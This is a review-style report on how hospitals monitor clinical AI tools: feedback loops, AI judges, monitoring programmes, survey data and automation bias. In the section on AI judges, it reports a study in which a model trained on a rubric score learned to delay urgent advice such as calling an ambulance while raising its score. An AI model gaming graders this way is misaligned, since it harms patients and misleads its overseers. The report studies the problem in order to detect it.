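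Even complete records of patient outcomes can mislead a hospital about a tool's accuracy if the tool's alerts change those outcomes. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Its PPV is 40%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 20 patients go into shock, and the PPV appears to fall to 20% even though the model hasn't changed.

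Retraining on these records would teach the model to underestimate the risk, as in the earlier example of sepsis patients who did well after early treatment. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, a model that has learned to estimate the risk at 20% would stop flagging such patients, and 40 in every 100 would again go into shock.

Treatment can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model deteriorates until only 20 of every 100 flagged patients would go into shock without treatment, and staff stop trusting the alerts and no longer act on them. The records still show 20 cases per 100 alerts, so a control chart stays flat although the true PPV has halved. Treatment can hide missed cases too. If a nurse notices that an unflagged patient is deteriorating and a doctor prevents the shock, that patient counts as a correct negative.

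This problem mainly affects tools that predict an event that treatment can prevent. An image reader that finds a tumour doesn't change whether the tumour is cancer, although it can change who has a biopsy.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers the simplest remedy, which is to evaluate the model only on patients who received standard care. This is easy but can mislead, because doctors tend to give extra treatment to the sickest patients. The remaining patients are healthier than average, so the model appears to overestimate risk.

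*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares more careful remedies. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and the extra treatment is a follow-up appointment after five days.

The most reliable option is to decide partly at random who gets the treatment. In the septic shock example, if a random quarter of the 100 flagged patients received only standard care, about 10 of those 25 would go into shock. Multiplying by four gives the correct total of 40. A hospital could perhaps justify this for follow-up appointments when there are too few for everyone, but it could not withhold antibiotics at random from patients who probably have sepsis.

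Without randomisation, statisticians can estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the records and weight the results in the same way. An untreated patient who had a 25% chance of going untreated counts as four. The method works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which nobody can verify. It also requires that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated, which becomes less likely as the model gets more accurate and doctors trust it more. The hospital also needs time to learn its doctors' treatment patterns before it can start monitoring.

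For their example, Feng and colleagues prefer a third approach, in which the model predicts two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. The hospital compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received, then looks for any group of patients whose predictions are too extreme. This needs no weights and no preliminary phase, but it still assumes that the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. An alarm is also harder to interpret than a fall in PPV, since it may concern only a small group or a fault the model had from the beginning. Many existing tools produce a single score and would need rebuilding to use this method.

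In simulations of 12 kinds of decline, this third approach was consistently the best of the methods that account for treatment. Monitoring the uncorrected PPV detected decline fastest when the model became worse for all patients, but was one of the slowest methods in some other cases. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the decline affected patients who received the treatment that doctors normally gave less often. Because the patients were simulated, these results are better evidence that the choice of method matters than of which method a hospital should use.

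### Free-text tools and the AI that grades them

The methods described so far compare an output with a diagnosis or an event, but a language model's answer may contain 20 statements, and there is no single correct text to compare it with. Clinicians also can't read every output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Automatic graders, also called AI judges, which developers use to test chatbots before release, can therefore help with monitoring too.

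Like clinicians who read a polished answer, AI judges often fail to notice what is missing. In a test of eight judge designs cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judges were good at detecting false statements in a clinical note, but barely better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They improved when the researchers had them check every fact in the conversation against the note. In a separate evaluation, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers about children's health that physicians considered unsafe.

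A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones, just as a test can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cases of a rare disease. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones still agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to know the judge's sensitivity for each kind of serious error.

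Monitoring is also harder because the judge can change as well as the tool. A vendor may update the judge's underlying model without changing the product's name, and small edits to the judge's instructions can also greatly affect its results. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital charting those results would have seen an apparent collapse in quality even though the notes were the same.

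Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks to tell these changes apart. The hospital keeps a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded and has the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the texts stay the same, a change in the scores probably means that the judge has changed. Clinicians also review a fresh random sample of the tool's current output without seeing the judge's verdicts.

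| Judge's scores on the fixed cases | Clinicians' findings on fresh cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | No sign of a change |
| Changed | Stable | The judge has changed |
| Stable | Worse | The tool or its patients have changed |
| Changed | Worse | The judge has changed, and so have the tool or its patients |

The third row is the most dangerous if the judge's scores for current output are also stable, because the scores then don't reflect the problem. For example, a note-writing tool might start omitting the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up advice, only the clinicians will notice.

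The hospital can check whether the tool itself has changed, rather than the mix of patients, by giving it the same questions again. Guan and colleagues cite a study that repeated a set of radiology exam questions after several months and found that GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Some of the changes may also not be drift, because language models can give different answers to the same question on the same day. A fair test would repeat each question several times on both dates and check whether the answers became less accurate, not just different.

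Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose a CUSUM that tracks how often clinicians disagree with the judge. Each disagreement would raise the score and each agreement would lower it, just as misses and detections do for an image reader. This is a sensible extension of an established method, but they do not report testing it. After an alarm, the hospital would again have to work out whether the judge, the tool or the mix of patients had changed.

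A judge becomes less useful as a monitor once developers use its scores to improve the tool. If they try 50 versions of a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, they favour versions whose errors the judge misses. In one study, researchers trained a model on the total score for a list of criteria. The model learned to delay urgent instructions, such as to call an ambulance, and made up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The judge's scores can therefore rise while the advice gets worse, so the hospital needs clinicians who had no role in the tuning to check the result.

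In these reviews, clinicians should include answers that the judge has passed, since no one else will look for errors there. The samples have to be large to rule out rare dangers. If a random sample of 100 notes contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be 3%, as with the 100 supervised AMIE chats. For software that writes a million notes a week, that would mean 30,000 dangerous notes. Finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%, or 1,000 a week.

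## What do hospital monitoring programmes do in practice?

A control chart can show that something about a tool has changed, but someone still has to look at the chart, find the cause and decide whether to switch the tool off. A monitoring programme assigns these jobs. Few hospitals have published results from such a programme, and most of the problems they report are cases where the software stopped working, not missed diagnoses.

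### From inventory to re-testing

A hospital that buys software to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays first needs an inventory of every AI tool it uses, with each tool's maker, version and purpose. Compiling one is difficult because buyers can't always tell that a product uses AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 software entries in the European Union's device database. The researchers found that 386 of the products used AI, but the database showed this for only 28.

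The hospital then runs the software in silent mode and compares its output with radiologists' reports. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* describes a small trial as the next stage, in which a few clinicians use the tool before the whole department gets it. These early results give the hospital a baseline for later comparison. If the software flagged 3% of X-rays in silent mode and flags 6% a year later, staff know that something has changed.

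Once the tool is in use, staff check it on a schedule. They might confirm every day that it is running, count its flags every week, and have a radiologist reread a random sample of X-rays every few months, including some that it didn't flag.

Monitoring results have to reach someone with the authority to act on them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of research on tools in use, found that monitoring was more useful when it had a clear owner, a route for escalating problems and a way to fix them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of American hospitals with predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it. The researchers compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. This works if each has a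 separate job, but if a committee, a department head and the IT staff share the same one, each may assume that another has done it.

The hospital also needs two thresholds, one for investigating a tool and a stricter one for switching it off, because false alarms are common and switching a tool off can be disruptive. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading of mammograms by 44%. If a screening service had reduced its staff in proportion and then switched the software off, the remaining radiologists would have had to read 79% more (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79). A switch-off rule therefore needs a plan for who does the work afterwards. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a failing tool, which the hospital would also use if the maker went out of business. For tools that keep learning and that nobody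 can monitor, it suggests short licences that end unless the tool passes new tests.

Without such rules, a hospital depends on complaints, like those that led the University of Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020. Nurses are much less likely to complain when a system fails to send an alert it should have sent.

After an alarm, staff look for the cause, which might be a new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update from the AI's maker. Before a corrected or updated version goes live, they run it on stored cases with known answers and compare its results with the old version's. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that went through five rounds of such testing before Moscow's public health insurance began paying for its readings in 2023.

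### Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

The most detailed account of a working programme comes from Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself and uses in patient care, where they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, take measurements or process images rather than name a disease, so not every lesson applies to diagnostic AI.

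Mayo has used the algorithms since 2019 but began monitoring them in earnest in 2024. Every day, automatic emails warn IT staff about crashes, and users report errors. Every week, the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scanners or patients have changed. Once a year, it collects users' opinions and reviews each algorithm for a steering committee.

The team found two failures through its simplest measure, the weekly number of runs. An algorithm that traces nerve fibres in the brain stopped running because the description attached to its scans had changed, so the software that routes images no longer recognised them. An algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped after changes to the hospital's computer systems. The team investigated, learned that another model could do the same job, and retired the broken one. Before 2024, radiologists often had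 to tell the team that results were missing.

A third problem took much longer to solve. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median time from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked different until the annual review compared them. Many involved a new type of CT scanner that produced large images with thin slices, which the algorithm couldn't handle. The algorithm processed some scans for more than an hour before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand. The team no longer sends such scans to the algorithm. A monthly comparison of all the failures might have revealed the pattern sooner.

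None of these problems was a diagnostic error. A wrong outline is harder to spot than a crash, which leaves a visible gap, because it can look much like a correct one. Mayo therefore relies on people to notice wrong outlines. Radiologists or imaging specialists formally review the output of eight algorithms. For three of these, the team also keeps the corrected outlines so it can measure accuracy directly. Staff look at the output of the other nine, but the system doesn't record their verdicts. Cook and colleagues don't report accuracy over time or any effect on patients' health.

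They don't report the programme's cost either, though running it clearly takes time from programmers, IT staff, analysts and radiologists. Mayo also has an advantage over most hospitals because it owns the data it used to develop the algorithms and can rewrite the algorithms when they fail.

### PACS-AI at six hospitals

PACS-AI is free software that lets hospitals run imaging models on their own computers and record how the models perform. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six Canadian institutions have installed it, but four use it mainly on stored images. The published usage figures come from the Montreal Heart Institute, where three models analyse angiograms (X-ray videos of the heart's arteries).

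A model can't reach clinicians until it has been through silent mode and has a label that states its purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses. When Kadoury and colleagues audited their collection of models, they found missing files, a label that listed the wrong type of image, and that a model could give different results with different versions of a common software library. Each model therefore comes with ten test exams, on which it must reproduce its original answers at every new hospital. If a model later breaches its limits for fairness between groups of patients, it goes back into silent mode, and the hospital withdraws the new version if the problem persists. Kadoury and colleagues don't report a case in which they applied this rule.

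Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal models received 607 jobs from 413 live exams and completed 515. The other 92 failed because the exam didn't include the kind of video the model needed. These failures are fairly safe, since the clinician gets no result rather than a wrong one.

Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated 638 of the models' reports, and 78% of the ratings were positive. In 41 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians said that the model had missed something clinically relevant. These make up 6% of all ratings, but that figure can't be used as a miss rate because clinicians chose which reports to rate, looked at doubtful cases more often than clear ones, and left about 3,600 reports unrated. Radiologists in Moscow agreed with the mammography software in 79% of 8,406 responses. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a case counts as agreement even if the radiologist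 and the software both miss a tumour.

The evidence is better for one of the Montreal models, which estimates how well the heart pumps. In 207 live patients at two hospitals, researchers compared its estimates with ultrasound scans taken within a week. The model identified clearly weakened hearts with an AUROC of 0.90. Nobody has yet shown that using PACS-AI improves patients' health.

### FAMOS and AEGIS in simulation

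FAMOS, the British service that Luis and colleagues tested on stored chest X-rays, is meant to let hospitals share monitoring results without sharing patients' data. Each hospital runs the AI products and the checks on its own computers and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. In the test, results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. But the team could not compare the two trusts' inputs or outputs, one of the main reasons to pool results, because of the data lost at one trust. The study shows that the software can be installed and run at two trusts, but not that it protects patients. The team didn't test what a hospital should do after an alarm, and left staffing and costs to future research.

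Tiredness may help to explain why readers at one trust came to accept more of the AI's findings. They were trainee radiologists who did the reviews alongside their normal duties and on-call work. At the other trust, where acceptance stayed level, the readers were mostly experienced radiographers who had dedicated sessions for the reviews. No individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit at either trust.

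AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, addresses re-testing. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, set out rules for deciding whether an updated model may replace the current one. AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of past patients and gives one of four verdicts. In the team's sepsis example, the rules were roughly these:

| Verdict on the new version | Condition |
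|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's |
| Conditional approval | The incoming patient data have changed moderately |
| Approve | None of these problems applies |

A separate alarm warns that the version already in use may be unsafe, for example because the incoming data have changed drastically. A hospital can therefore learn that it should reject the new version and that the old one may also be unsafe.

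The researchers tested the AEGIS rules on 11 versions of a sepsis model built from public records. AEGIS approved the first six, which used ordinary data from one hospital. The researchers then added data from another hospital and deliberately corrupted some records. Together, these changes triggered every possible verdict. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch unplanned problems.

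AEGIS sent a version with 70.2% sensitivity to clinical review because the first version had reached 72.3%, yet it approved the next version, whose sensitivity was only 69.7%. The rules would otherwise have sent this version to review too, but the alarm had gone off for the model in use, and the team treats that as a reason to replace the model faster. This makes sense only if the replacement copes better with the changed data, which a test on past patients can't establish.

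A second trial, on brain tumour scans, raises the opposite worry, that a fixed test set could keep a better model out of use if a hospital's patients have changed permanently. AEGIS rejected the last five of 12 updates because they did worse than the seventh on the fixed set of scans. Each update was also tested on the newest scans available at the time, and four of the rejected five scored higher on theirs than the seventh had on its own, though the later scans may have been easier.

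The researchers also tested whether AEGIS could distinguish one hospital's real data from another's. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms. It flagged only 11% of batches of 200 patients and none of the batches of 100, so a small hospital might wait a long time for a warning. None of the tests involved live patients. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and did not measure the staff time the system would need.

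### How many hospitals monitor their AI?

American hospitals answer a yearly survey about their information technology. Chang and colleagues found that 71% of them used predictive AI within their health record software in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The term covers machine learning and older statistical models, for purposes from detecting sepsis to predicting missed appointments. Hospitals that used it also said what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data:

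| Type of check | 2023: any models | 2023: all or most | 2024: any models | 2024: all or most | 2024: don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked at least some of their models barely changed in a year, but clearly more hospitals checked most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figures, but it uses the same surveys and so is not independent confirmation.

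The reported share of hospitals that evaluate their AI can vary widely with the counting method. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* puts in-house evaluation at 44% in 2023, which matches the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias. Including hospitals that checked only a few models raises the figure to 73%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also uses the stricter count. That count is better for safety, because a hospital that checks one model in ten is not usefully monitoring its AI.

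Only about 3% of hospitals said they monitored none of their models, while 18% didn't know. The person answering is supposed to know the most about the hospital's information technology, so if that person doesn't know, probably no one there is clearly responsible for monitoring.

### What a "yes" can hide

Hospitals answered a question about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so one that checked a model once after launch could give the same answer as one that tracked it every day. The question didn't cover which measures hospitals used, whether they looked for patients the model had missed, or what would make them switch a model off.

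A hospital that answers "most models" may also be leaving out its most dangerous ones. In 2024, 61% of hospitals with predictive AI used it for billing and 67% for scheduling. A hospital with ten models could truthfully answer "most" if it monitored the eight that handle bills and appointments but not the two that predict sepsis and deterioration.

These figures probably leave out many AI tools that read medical images, because the 2024 survey covered only models that show their results in the health record software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025, and that nearly three-quarters of those hospitals got it only from sources other than the maker of their record software.

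Nobody checks the hospitals' survey answers, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that didn't respond tended to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a larger group. Both research teams weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting can't help if hospitals that monitor their AI are more willing to answer questions about it. The answers may also not be independent. Nearly identical shares of for-profit hospitals reported checking most of their models for accuracy (83%), checking most for bias (83%) and monitoring most of them (81%), possibly because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

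Some hospitals may not even have an inventory of their models. The share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, according to Huang and colleagues. Such a large increase could partly reflect changes in the survey or in who filled it in, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will struggle to report a fault.

The monitoring figures also predate most hospitals' use of generative AI. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, but they give no figures for monitoring. In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks separately about the evaluation of predictive and generative AI, and also about specific tools, such as sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding in the brain.

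### Small hospitals, staff and cost

Large hospitals are more likely than small ones to use predictive AI and to monitor it, but belonging to a group of hospitals seems to matter even more. These are Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024:

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of those, monitor all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
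| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a group | 86% | 62% |

A likely reason is that hospitals in a group can share one monitoring team. Much of the work depends on the number of tools, not the number of patients. Suppose monitoring one AI tool that reads scans takes 100 hours of staff time a year. That is 9 seconds per scan at a hospital that runs the tool on 40,000 scans a year, but 3 minutes per scan at one that runs it on 2,000, which may be more time than the tool saves. The smaller hospital also learns less from monitoring because it sees fewer confirmed cases.

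The 100 hours are an invented figure, because none of the four programmes has published its costs. Hospitals still have costs when the software is free. Each one that installs PACS-AI has to connect it to its own image archive and network, and needs access to powerful graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Kadoury and colleagues found these daily operations harder than the work on the models. They also struggled to get clinicians to give feedback routinely.

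Even teaching hospitals differ widely in how they evaluate AI. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites researchers who conducted interviews at academic medical centres and classed each centre's arrangements as "well-defined", "emerging" or "interpersonal", depending partly on its resources. An arrangement that relies on personal contacts may work well but fail when the person who knows the tool leaves.

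### What the contract lets a hospital see

A hospital that buys a tool can monitor only what the maker allows it to record. It needs the score for every patient, not just the alerts. If a patient with sepsis never triggered an alert, the score shows whether the model put the patient's risk just below the alert threshold or far below it. Lowering the threshold can fix only the first kind of miss. The hospital also needs to know which software version produced each result, to be told about updates, and to have the right to keep the data and share it with other hospitals.

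There is little published evidence on how often contracts deny these things. In an abstract for the *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, Paige Nong and colleagues name vendor transparency as one of the main challenges for health systems, along with governance and resources. Hospitals also can't count on makers to monitor the tools for them. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

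A hospital can get around some of these limits. FAMOS and Stanford's brain-bleed monitor, for example, don't need access to a product's internal calculations. A hospital can also rerun the same stored scans every month. If a locked model gives a different answer to the same scan, either the maker has updated it or something in the hospital's systems has changed. This costs little, but the hospital needs a contract that lets it run test cases.

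## Can clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Even in a hospital that doesn't monitor its AI, a clinician usually sees a tool's output before anyone acts on it, and most rules for medical AI depend on that check. According to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, every NHS trust in England will have AI for reading chest X-rays by 2029, as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, with clinicians in control. AHRQ points out that such arrangements depend on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

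### Wrong advice on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

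| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, yet they got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The radiologists saw advice on every image, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice and doesn't show how they would have done without any. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a radiologist would meet in practice, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

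*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who use AI, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. An image that the AI leaves unmarked can therefore also mislead a reader. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were few readers and the researchers chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

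Experience seems to protect readers from the AI's mistakes better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

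Colleagues can mislead clinicians too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second radiologist's opinion could therefore cause some of the same harm when it is wrong.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered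 it by 11.3 points. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

On these figures, the AI would help clinicians on average if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 20%). But an average benefit could hide serious harm to one group, since a model with this bias would be wrong about the same kind of patient every time.

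Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to use the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

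A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. Many of the shared mistakes would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

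The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis, which was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors were also not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a clinic.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

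### Do explanations, ratings or training help?

Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians a heatmap with each prediction, showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the age-biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. This should have been a warning, but the biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps, not significantly less than the 11.3 points without them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it.

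Seeing an AI's written reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other two formats made no significant difference.

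Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the gain may have come from better advice. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks thorough.

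Dratsch suggested in 2023 that showing a system's confidence might reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tests a version of this idea. Seventy-two doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained planted errors in half of the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

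This is the most promising remedy so far, but the test was probably easier than real practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models tend to make their own mistakes on hard cases, where other models may fail too, as the five models in Stanford's brain-bleed monitor did. If the other models made the same mistake, a green light would make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

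Nobody has shown that training solves the problem. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the errors' effect. Practice may not be enough either, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

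### When are a doctor and an AI better together?

In the German PRAIM study of breast screening, radiologists and AI software together caught more cancers than either would have alone. The software's warnings led radiologists to cancers on scans they had first judged clear, and radiologists found others on scans that the software had tagged as normal. Two radiologists read each scan, so even without the warnings, one might have caught some of the cancers the other missed.

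In other settings, adding a human to the AI makes the result worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A JAMA essay of August 2026, which Medical Economics summarises, argues that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it generally also beats the two together.

Whether a doctor improves on an AI's accuracy depends on which answers the doctor overrules. The pair gains a case when the doctor corrects a wrong answer and loses one when the doctor replaces a right answer, so to do better than the AI alone, the doctor must correct errors in more than half of the cases they overrule. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, a doctor who overruled answers at random would pick a wrong one only 10% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99%, that figure would fall to 1%, but the doctor would still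 need to be right in more than half of the cases they overruled. Doctors therefore need to become much better at recognising the AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, but when a radiologist overrules a "normal" tag and orders another test, a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed cancer would. A radiologist working with the AI can therefore have lower overall accuracy than the AI alone and still be better for patients.

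Sánchez suggests that clinicians and AI work best together when the AI's output is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the results on breast screening and written cases, though nobody has tested it directly. Timing may matter too. In PRAIM, the warning appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan clear, so the radiologist's first opinion was formed without it.

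### Why staff ignore correct alerts

Clinicians can accept wrong outputs because of automation bias and ignore correct ones because of alert fatigue. When most alerts are false, ignoring one is often reasonable, because the alert is probably wrong and checking it would take time from other patients. According to Sánchez, only 12% of the alerts from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model were right in the 2021 study at Michigan.

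Suppose ten patients in a hospital develop sepsis in a week. An AI tool flags six of them and also raises 44 false alerts, which gives it a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 12%. If staff have time to check only ten of the 50 alerts properly, and can't tell in advance which are true, they will find on average 1.2 of the ten patients, so the tool's sensitivity in practice is 12%.

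A less sensitive tool could do better. If the hospital raised the threshold so that the tool flagged only four of the ten patients but produced 20 alerts in total, staff who checked ten alerts would find two of those patients on average. Telling staff to be more vigilant would help much less, since it wouldn't give them more time.

Clinicians also ignore good advice for reasons other than false alerts. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers disregarded many red alerts, even though experts judged most of the alerts to be sound.

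### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who come to rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish colonoscopy centres. They examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced detection software and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

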